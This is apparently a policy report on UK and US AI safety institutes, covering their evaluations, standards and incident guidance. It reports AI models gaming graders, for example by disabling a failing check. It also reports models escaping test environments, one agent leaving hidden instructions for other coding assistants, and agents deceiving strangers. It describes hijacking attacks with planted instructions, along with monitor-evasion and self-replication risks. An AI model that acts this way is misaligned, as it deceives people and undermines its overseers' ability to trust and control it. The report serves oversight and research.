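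The British staff used 14 groups of tasks, more than half of them from METR, and sorted them by how long a human expert would need. The upgraded Sonnet succeeded in 66% of attempts at software engineering, compared with 64% for its predecessor, and in 47% of attempts at general reasoning. It did far worse on the two machine-learning tasks, which take an expert between one and six hours. It solved one of these in one of ten attempts and never solved the other, which required it to remove duplicates from a million pairs of sentences quickly. Sonnet tried more approaches than the other models, but unlike most programmers, it never tested its program on a small part of the data first.

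In December the two institutes did the same for OpenAI's o1, but did not test its defences against malicious requests. The version they received had trouble using tools, so staff changed the scaffold to help it recover from errors. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that, even with this change, o1 averaged 48% on the American challenges, against 49% for the best comparison model. On the British software tasks, o1 succeeded half the time and the best comparison model 67% of the time.

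The comparison models in December included the upgraded Sonnet, which had scored 57% on the American challenges a month earlier. This time it scored at least eight points lower because of some combination of chance and changes to the set-up. That drop was nearly as large as the gap between the two Sonnets in November, so small differences in such scores are poor evidence that one model is more autonomous than another.

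The tests do support the rougher conclusion that in late 2024 the best agents could often finish technical work that takes an expert less than an hour, but rarely managed longer machine-learning jobs. The two institutes warned that their results did not show whether a model was safe to release, and that a user with more time or money might get it to do more. They did not test whether either model would act against its instructions when it had the chance. The UK institute later built such tests, described above, but the US centre has published nothing similar.

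### Agents that obey strangers

An agent may also act against its operator because an attacker has hidden instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. This is called agent hijacking. The agent receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it can follow the attacker's instructions as if they came from the operator.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI (the US centre's abbreviation from 2025), describes experiments from January 2025 on agents running the upgraded Sonnet. The staff used AgentDojo, a public testing framework from ETH Zurich in which an agent does routine office, travel, messaging or banking work and comes across planted instructions. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Attackers from the American and British institutes then jointly developed new attacks on this model,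 which succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used to develop them. The new attacks were tuned to office work but also succeeded in the other three settings.

The staff also repeated five attacks 25 times each, because a real attacker can usually try again. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each try, 25 tries would almost always have been enough, so some attacks must have failed much more consistently than others.

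About a year later the centre helped to analyse a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model was hijacked at least once. The success rate of attacks varied widely between models, and the more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on a resistant model often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was rare.

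This research is about security, so the model's own inclinations matter less than whether it can tell who is entitled to instruct it. But it is also relevant to loss of control. First, the jump from 11% to 81% is good experimental support for Souly and colleagues' advice to test for sabotage by searching hard for misbehaviour instead of relying on a fixed list of scenarios. Second, a misaligned agent can itself be the attacker, so a defence against hijacking would also make it harder for one misbehaving agent to recruit others. In July 2026, for example, Mythos 5 left hidden instructions for strangers' coding assistants.

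### Cheating as a fault in the test

The US centre published a study of cheating by AI agents more than seven months before the UK institute did. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how the centre's staff used a language model to search transcripts of past tests for cheating, then checked its findings by hand. The staff sorted the successful cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer, for instance by looking up a published walkthrough of a hacking challenge. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

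Some of the grader gaming was very simple. One test required an agent to crash a server by exploiting a particular software flaw, but GPT-4o overwhelmed the server with data instead. In another case, OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a check in a program fail, but it disabled the check.

Successful cheating was rare on public benchmarks, at 0.1% to 0.3% of runs for each kind, but it reached 4.8% on the centre's own set of hacking tasks. These figures are lower bounds, because the search could miss cases. CAISI reports that failed attempts were much more common. On one set of hacking challenges, all 14 models sometimes tried to guess the hidden answer, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was correct. Only o3 and GPT-5, two of the newer and more capable models in the sample, solved challenges in this set by finding the answer online, and GPT-5 did so more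 often than o3.

The UK institute's later rates of 7.8% to 14.1% are not evidence that models had become worse, because they count failed attempts and come from different tests. The two bodies also asked different questions. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, so nobody needs to guess what the model intended. They therefore recommend reading transcripts, closing the gaps and stating the rules clearly.

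For loss of control, the more important question is whether a model knowingly breaks a rule. The UK institute's study looked for evidence of this. The American study provides material for investigating it, but its purpose was to get accurate scores. CAISI's follow-up, *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, likewise presents transcript reading as a way to find faults in measurement. Kouremetis's experiment showed that better rules are only part of the answer.

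### Chinese models and American ones

Since the renaming, the centre has published several assessments of Chinese models. It found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the centre tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. That July, the UK institute compared open and closed models on cyber tasks alone and estimated a gap of four to seven months.

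The two institutes then jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Moonshot planned to make the weights public within days. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one solves it about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's position is uncertain because it is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

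On that benchmark, the model had to write programs that exploit known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest model with downloadable weights. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which was the most serious result. The best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it initial access. They added that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model's own safeguards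 did not stop it from attempting any of this.

The work is useful as an assessment of misuse, since governments learned from it what anyone would soon be able to download. It also has some bearing on autonomous replication, because a model could obtain somewhere to run by breaking into poorly defended machines, and a developer cannot withdraw weights that strangers have already copied. But the staff measured only what Kimi K3 could do under instruction. The same model escaped a testing environment in August, according to a letter about the centre that Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department. An assessment of cyber skill could not have shown how likely such an escape was.

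### Misalignment as a security risk

The centre's standards work best shows how much priority it has given to loss of control since 2025. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which sought advice from companies and researchers that January, lists three kinds of risk that come specifically from putting an AI model inside an agent. The first is attack by outsiders, including hijacking. The second is a model with a deliberately planted hidden weakness. The third is a model that nobody has tampered with but that threatens security anyway, for example because it pursues "misaligned objectives".

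The centre recognised misalignment as one risk among several, but defined the harm narrowly, as a threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, the three things computer security traditionally protects. An agent that leaked its employer's files would clearly fit this definition. Mythos 5's behaviour six months later, when it invented people to put pressure on a stranger, fits less easily because the main harm was to a person's judgement.

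The centre asked practical questions that would apply to either kind of danger: how to limit what an agent can reach, how to monitor it, when a person should have to approve its actions and whether unwanted actions can be undone. It gave economic as well as public safety reasons for asking, since insecure agents could slow the adoption of AI.

In February NIST announced an initiative on standards for agents. NIST (2026) described its work that April as adapting existing cybersecurity guidance to agents, finding ways to identify agents and authorise what they do, taking part in international standards work, and researching measurement. Identifying agents could help with loss of control, because investigators need to know whose agent did what. The immediate use is in ordinary business, where a bank, for example, has to know whether an agent asking for a payment acts for its customer.

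NIST had also begun work on AI incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from May 2026, starts from the government's AI Action Plan, which calls for planning to minimize disruption to critical services if AI systems fail. The danger considered at that stage was a breakdown, but by October the American agencies were also preparing for agents that work well and do something nobody wanted.

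### The October 2026 guidance

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that run agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies coined the term "SI control incident" for such incidents, according to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyer's summary in National Law Review.

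In such an incident, one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that undermine the limits or human oversight set by the operator. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The agencies' examples go beyond computer security and include making unauthorised payments, contacting outsiders without permission and misusing machinery. They also defined a near miss as a case in which an incident was an imminent or foreseeable risk but did not happen.

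The American definition of a control incident covers implicit limits as well as explicit ones, which matters because operators rarely think of everything. In July, the UK institute had not told its agents that they must not deceive members of the public. An agent could have claimed that it broke no written rule, but its behaviour would still have been a control incident under this definition.

The word "uninstructed" is harder to apply. The agencies exclude actions directed by the operator or "any adversarial source", so a hijacked agent does not count. The distinction is less clear when agents influence one another. In July, some agents found instructions that an earlier Mythos 5 agent had left in public and followed them up. If the earlier agent counts as an adversarial source, an investigator might record one control incident and several hijackings. If it does not, there were several control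 incidents. The choice would change the count but not the danger, and such cases will probably become more common as companies run more agents side by side.

The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Several of them assume a capable agent that may be working against its operators:

- Operators should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their set-up, and should let them reach only approved addresses on a network.
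- They should block the routes by which an agent could keep itself running, particularly copying its own weights or running a model where nobody monitors it.
- They should protect monitors and logs from the agents, and treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it.
- After an incident they should shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones, and check the facts with people and with models from a different family.
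- Before restarting, they should replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

The second of these closely matches what the UK institute's replication benchmark measures. The third addresses the weakness that the institute and Anthropic both found in monitors that read a model's reasoning. The agencies also recommend recovery methods that do not make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Penalising a model in training each time a monitor catches it might teach it to avoid the monitor.

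Much of this matches what the UK institute had promised for its own tests in August. The incidents of the summer had evidently made similar lessons obvious on both sides of the Atlantic. The American agencies addressed them to every organisation that trains or evaluates agents, where the institute's promises had covered only itself. (On 12 October the institute had published its own views on good practice for frontier companies.)

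All ten practices are voluntary, except where the law already requires organisations to report incidents. The agencies also ask organisations to report control incidents and near misses to the renamed US centre and a new NSA centre, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. If companies did so, the US centre would have a record of misaligned behaviour in real operations, which no laboratory test can provide. That would be a more distinctive contribution than anything it has published on the subject so far.

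### A centre without a permanent head

It is doubtful that the centre can use such reports. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. Other staff have left too, and the centre has stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from 8 November.

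The centre stopped publishing its findings soon after the Kimi K3 assessment of 23 July. By 13 August Khanna was objecting that it no longer published its results on Chinese models, and other members of Congress were asking why its reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped. The October guidance shows that the centre still helps write advice. It may also still be testing models in private, so outsiders can't tell whether it now studies loss of control experimentally. It is somewhat awkward for the centre to withhold its findings while asking companies to be open about their incidents.

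Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, so the centre's work on loss of control might reach more powerful people in Washington while outsiders find it harder to check what those people are told. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre, but said that President Trump had commissioned a report on the risks from his council of science advisers.

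In autumn 2026 the centre therefore got a new name and guidance that treats misaligned agents as a serious problem, but it also became a weaker organisation. The guidance is a real change of priority since January, when misalignment came third in a list about security. It is less clear whether anyone at the centre has the time or authority to follow it with research.

### The international network

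Governments with institutes of this kind formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. By February 2026 the network had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American bodies had done earlier.

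Members started with an easy exercise. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with downloadable weights, on three public benchmarks, including one in 14 languages. Their technical staff met weekly to compare results. NIST acknowledged that two of the benchmarks had probably become too easy to separate good models from better ones. The members accepted this because they wanted to learn how to run a test together and did not expect new findings about the model.

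A joint exercise in July 2025 moved on to agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. UK AISI presented it as a way to improve methods of testing agents. Fraud and cyber threats are mainly matters of misuse. Leaks are more relevant to misalignment, because an agent can disclose a secret without any attacker asking for it, through carelessness or because disclosure helps it finish a task. But a test for leaks does not by itself distinguish a careless agent from one pursuing an aim of its own. Järviniemi and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of runs to study that distinction.

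In July 2026 members met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference, as the network completed its first best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators. These are independent organisations that test other people's models. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance explains how to choose a test that suits the question, make results comparable, keep improving a test until it brings out a model's real ability, keep logs and find faults. It builds on NIST's guidelines, so the US still contributes here even where its centre publishes little itself.

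This work isn't specific to misalignment, but it addresses problems that have affected misalignment research. For example, the UK institute's continuation test found a much lower sabotage rate for Mythos Preview in July 2026 than in April, after changes to the method and the version of the model. If one institute has trouble comparing its own results three months apart, results from ten institutes will be much harder to compare without shared rules. Advice on bringing out a model's full ability also matters, because a developer's argument that its model can't replicate itself depends on testers having tried hard enough to get it to do so.

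Shared rules help evaluators measure the same thing in the same way, but people still disagree about what to measure in research on misalignment. Two institutes could follow the guidance perfectly and still reach different conclusions about whether a model that holds back an email is scheming, cautious or confused.

### Contributions from other members

Three members published essays for the Seoul meeting. Singapore's AI Safety Institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, in realistic surroundings, and measuring how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. This is good advice for research on autonomous AI, because what an agent can do depends heavily on its tools and permissions, and a tester who checked only the outcome would miss that an agent had deceived somebody to complete its task.

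The Canadian AI Safety Institute argued that evaluators should disclose as much as possible about the purpose and methods of their tests, but withhold details that could help an attacker or give models the answers in advance. The UK institute similarly withheld some details of its replication tests, so outsiders cannot repeat them in full. Canada's proposal would not solve that problem, but it would at least require evaluators to explain what they had tried to measure.

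France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) recommended that evaluators with limited time, computing power and access start from the decision a test is meant to inform and ask which results would change it. It advised them to run light tests next and go deeper only if these find something. The UK institute had described a similar sequence in 2024 for models it received shortly before release. The approach is particularly risky when testing for misalignment, because models can most easily recognise light tests as tests, and a clean result might end the inquiry too early.

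These essays contribute to a shared discussion of method and do not cover everything the three institutes study at home. The Canadian and Australian institutes have contributed to alignment research itself by backing the Alignment Project.

Governments have also made bilateral agreements. The UK institute announced a collaboration on AI safety research with Inria, France's national computing institute, in February 2024 and a partnership with the Canadian institute that May. In May 2026 it agreed with the Australian institute to share research findings and collaborate on evaluation practice. Germany, which has no seat of its own in the network, signed a joint statement on advanced AI with Britain in June 2026. Such agreements can spread methods and staff, but announcing them is weak evidence that the partners have done research together.

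The network's next task is more relevant to loss of control. After Seoul, members planned to agree on further best practices, paying particular attention to what agents can do. They will have to settle questions that the two leading institutes have so far answered separately, such as whether an agent under test should have internet access and how closely people should monitor it.

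## Did any of this research become a safeguard in use?

Showing that an institute's research became a safeguard requires evidence of the finding, the developer's response, and the resulting change to a model or procedure. The fact that a change came after the finding is weak evidence by itself, because developers also learn from their own tests and accidents.

Work on misuse has improved safeguards in use. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described how the British and American institutes help them find and repair weaknesses in their models' defences. According to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the work benefited from deep access, including to private tools and details of the defences.

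Fixes for misalignment are harder to verify than fixes for filter bypasses. If a tester finds a phrase that gets past a filter, the developer can block the phrase and the tester can try it again. A model's tendency to exceed its instructions can only be measured as a rate, which changes with the wording of the test and the version of the model. Even when the rate falls, people can disagree about the cause, as Anthropic and the UK institute do over the models that followed Mythos 5.

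### Findings that developers have published

Anthropic has had the most opportunity of any company to act on misalignment findings, since most of the institute's published sabotage tests cover its models. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 includes the institute's results, even the unflattering figure for Mythos 5, which is good evidence that Anthropic consulted the institute. Evidence that it changed something in response would be, for example, a statement that it wrote new training examples because of Mythos 5's results on the continuation test.

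Opus 5, released less than two months after Anthropic published the institute's earlier warning about Mythos 5, almost never continued sabotage. Anthropic may not have had to fix anything to get this low rate, because the earlier Opus models had never shown Mythos 5's problem to the same degree.

A newer Mythos model would be a better comparison. But no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it, according to a letter from the institute quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

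Anthropic's September 2026 experiment with extra training on good conduct included a finding and a response, but the finding came from the company's own tests.

### Safeguards that followed accidents

OpenAI has described broader changes. In July 2026 its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had restructured the systems its researchers use to train and test models. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the isolated environment, so that staff can find weak barriers. It also monitors all internal use of frontier models with tools and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

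If OpenAI does what it describes, these fully count as safeguards against loss of control, because they restrain real agents now. But the company attributes the main changes to the Hugging Face attack, and the institutes' published advice is unlikely to have prompted them because it came out later. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that OpenAI issued on 29 September. The UK institute published its best practices for developers on 12 October, and the American agencies followed four days later. The UK institute may have influenced OpenAI privately, since it says it talks to industry partners every day.

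Some of OpenAI's September guidelines address problems that the institute had documented. OpenAI recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block a model from proceeding. It also advised them to store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and to stop automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise its reasoning. But anyone running capable agents that summer would have encountered the same problems, so the overlap does not prove that the institute's work influenced the guidelines.

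Safety cases are a stronger candidate. The institute began promoting them for advanced AI in August 2024, and the next month it announced an invitation-only conference where companies and researchers would work on frontier safety frameworks. In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and by November the company listed them among the processes it had introduced. The institute probably helped make the idea familiar but did not invent it. OpenAI compared its efforts with aviation and nuclear power, which used safety cases long before AI companies did.

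The institute clearly caused developers to reconsider a procedure in one case. After the July incident, Anthropic set new rules for outside testers and OpenAI promised to review its existing rules. These rules may well prevent harm, but they came from the institute's mistake and apply to outside testing.

The institute also studies how to limit the harm that misaligned agents could do. Companies have security reasons to keep quiet about their internal defences, so one could adopt this work without the public knowing.

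### Software that other testers use

The institute's most widely used product is Inspect, its free testing software. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (AI Security Institute, June 2026) reports that Apollo Research, a British company that evaluates AI systems, replaced its own testing software with Inspect after a three-month trial, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. It also reports that METR runs its evaluations on a platform that METR built on top of Inspect. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use the software, some of them in the United States.

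More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code, and a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made tests. The institute has since added Inspect Scout and Transect, which help staff analyse transcripts, and optstop, which ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. Optstop should be useful for research on misalignment, where rare behaviour takes thousands of runs to measure.

The Engineering Playbook explains the equipment and procedures around the software. It has five layers, which other organisations can adopt separately or together.

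| Layer | What it helps an organisation do |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Write tests that other people can repeat and compare across companies' models |
| Isolate | Run tests safely, with stronger containment for riskier work |
| Connect | Keep a record of requests to companies' models and control their cost |
| Run | Give researchers the machines, data and computing power they need |
| Scale | Run the largest downloadable models on supercomputers |

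Most of this is testing capacity, except for the layer called Isolate. The institute has also released tools for running agents in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and other government institutions have adopted them. A sandbox restrains a real agent during a test, so these tools are the best example of an institute's work becoming a safeguard that others use. They protect the public from agents being tested, but not from agents in use at companies.

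They also depend on how people use them. The institute published the Playbook on 18 June, about five weeks before its agents began trying to deceive strangers on the internet.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the standard for public bodies, assurance firms and AI companies, which would lower costs for new testers and let the institute keep shaping the field. But any faults in Inspect would then affect everyone who used it. Models might also learn to recognise such a widely used test environment, which would make evaluation awareness worse.

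The institute's software is harder to take back than access to a model. METR relies on that software while carrying out the independent review of the institute's July incident. This would be awkward if the institute could withdraw the software, but METR can keep running and changing its copy whatever the institute thinks of the review.

### The October best practices

On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute addressed developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. It argued that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices that companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems. It was especially concerned that dangers now appear while a company is still developing a model, so a test shortly before release would come too late.

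The institute drew on three years of testing and on its work with industry and the US centre. It said it did not want to impose requirements and would develop the practices with companies, and it hoped the practices could later inform formal technical standards.

Companies have had less than two months to respond, so it is too early to judge the advice by whether they have adopted it. The institute is proposing standards for the G20 countries to discuss, and Burnham wants their leaders to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Even if the negotiations succeed, developers would still have to put the standards into practice.

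The US centre's incident practices are another case of testing leading to advice. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they draw on the centre's experience of running secure tests of frontier models, and that a working group in a NIST consortium commented on them. According to National Law Review, the agencies advise organisations to assess the risks before starting a training run, and to begin or resume only when their leaders are satisfied. OpenAI's reviews between stages resemble this advice, but OpenAI has not attributed them to the agencies and says the changes began with the July attack.

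### Has testing delayed a risky release?

Even if developers never adopt a particular finding, testing could make them more careful. The AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that independent evaluations encourage companies to do their best on safety. A company that expects outsiders to find a problem has a reason to fix it first or to postpone the release.

The best-known delay of 2026 does not directly support this argument. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Tom Duff Gordon, one of the company's policy chiefs, told MPs in October that the model "hadn't progressed enough with alignment". He presented this as OpenAI's own finding. The prospect of outside tests may have affected the decision, but nothing he said suggests it did.

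According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, Duff Gordon told the same hearing that OpenAI would immediately investigate a warning from the institute or the British intelligence agencies and could halt a model's training or release. Lord Booth-Smith said that after such a warning Anthropic would withdraw a model if it saw convincing evidence of danger. Both added that their companies do not fully control models hosted by other firms.

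For now the institute has to rely on such promises. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told the MPs that the institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model it considers dangerous, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

Evidence of misalignment is especially unlikely to count as convincing. The institute's finding about GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks, for example, came from simulations with the cyber filters off, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that it was weak evidence about the version on sale.

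Thresholds agreed in advance would make the companies' promises easier to enforce, at least in public. A company might commit to delaying any model that deceives outsiders in more than, say, 1% of runs of a specified test. In 2024 the institute similarly planned to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decide beforehand which results would count as crossing them. A threshold for behaviour would be harder to design, because a model that recognised the test could stay below it.

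Deterrence is also hard to observe. If a company quietly fixes a fault before handing over a model, outsiders don't see the fault, so the lack of a clear example does not prove that testing has no effect. But a test that a company can skip, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, is a weak deterrent.

### Should public bodies leave safeguards to developers?

These results may reflect a sensible division of labour. In 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that the companies are "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models". Only the developer can change a frontier model's training. It also knows the system best and has the computing power to try new methods. An institute that designed safeguards might also become reluctant to find fault with them.

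In *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, argues that the AI Security Institute should not become a regulator because it would risk losing its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. Engineers may speak more freely to visiting scientists than to officials who can punish their employer.

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes turning the institute into an independent regulator with the authority to enforce safety standards, because companies' commitments are still voluntary. Shortly before the Seoul summit in May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, had already argued in *Safety first?* that the British approach was failing to give adequate assurance that systems were safe. It recommended new legal powers, and tests of AI in particular settings alongside the regulators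 for those settings.

The argument for a division of labour explains why developers should build the safeguards, but they may still not build them. An institute's findings reduce risk only if developers have a reason to use them. When a safeguard is expensive or delays a product, a voluntary system lets the developer, which would bear the expense or delay, decide whether to adopt it.

Some people think that public promises and private auditors can give companies a reason to use such safeguards. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the flexibility this gives companies, which can choose an auditor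 without waiting for the government to license one. Cato adds that the US Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a company that breaks a public promise.

But the accord contains no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. The accord also does not specify what the auditors must test. A company that picks and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. The institutes do not have that problem, because governments fund them, but they have a different one.

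### Independence on borrowed models

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days. Ministers never confirmed that it had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. By 12 October the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

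The institute's 2024 scheme allowed roughly seventeen days for automated tests and a closer look by hand, so a gap of that length could take away most of its chance to examine a model before release. The episode also showed that the institute depends on the American government's goodwill as well as the companies'. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that anyone who relies on "someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is.

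The institute's publications give little support to critics' worry that a body in this position will soften its findings to keep its access. It published the Astra result on 28 September, while its access to new models was in doubt, and it has reported cheating by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The AI Security Institute says developers keep working with it because its tests are rigorous and grounded in real risks. That explanation is flattering, but it is consistent with companies returning after bad results.

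These examples are not conclusive, because outsiders cannot see what the institute chose not to publish or investigate. Company money is a smaller concern for the tests themselves, since it goes to outside researchers through the Alignment Project, while the public pays for the institute's staff.

With a legal right to test models, the institute would no longer risk being excluded, but its access might not be as good, because the repairs to misuse defences relied on private tools and details that engineers chose to share. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also points out that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would struggle to control how a Californian company uses an unreleased model for its own research, and the institute's sabotage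 tests focus on the danger from that use.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They propose that it support Britain's market for AI testing, with Inspect as common infrastructure and an accreditation body to certify firms. They also want it to research neglected subjects, such as tracing what agents do. They think a country that is not an AI superpower can act as an honest broker. They advise the institute against becoming a research funder because that could overstretch its technical staff. On that view the Alignment Project was a distraction, although grants also pay for work that the institute's own staff have no time to do.

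### Making developers act

The Commons committee proposes that ministers decide which risks are acceptable, the institute supply technical evidence, and a new regulator enforce the rules. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could pause high-risk training and tests, require independent checks of companies' safety claims, and delay or ban a release. Separating these roles would protect the institute's reputation as a scientific body while giving its findings legal force. However, the two bodies would probably compete for the same few experts, and the committee says the institute's work depends on its access to talent.

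Two developers have asked for some form of binding rules. At the October hearing, Booth-Smith said that voluntary commitments were not enough, and Duff Gordon suggested starting with mandatory incident reporting. Google DeepMind's representative preferred to focus on standards, and Meta's representative praised Britain's existing sector regulators.

On 12 October Narayan announced government amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help protect organisations from loss-of-control risks. They would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The institute will also work with other public bodies on ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. The details are still unsettled, including which organisations would have to report.
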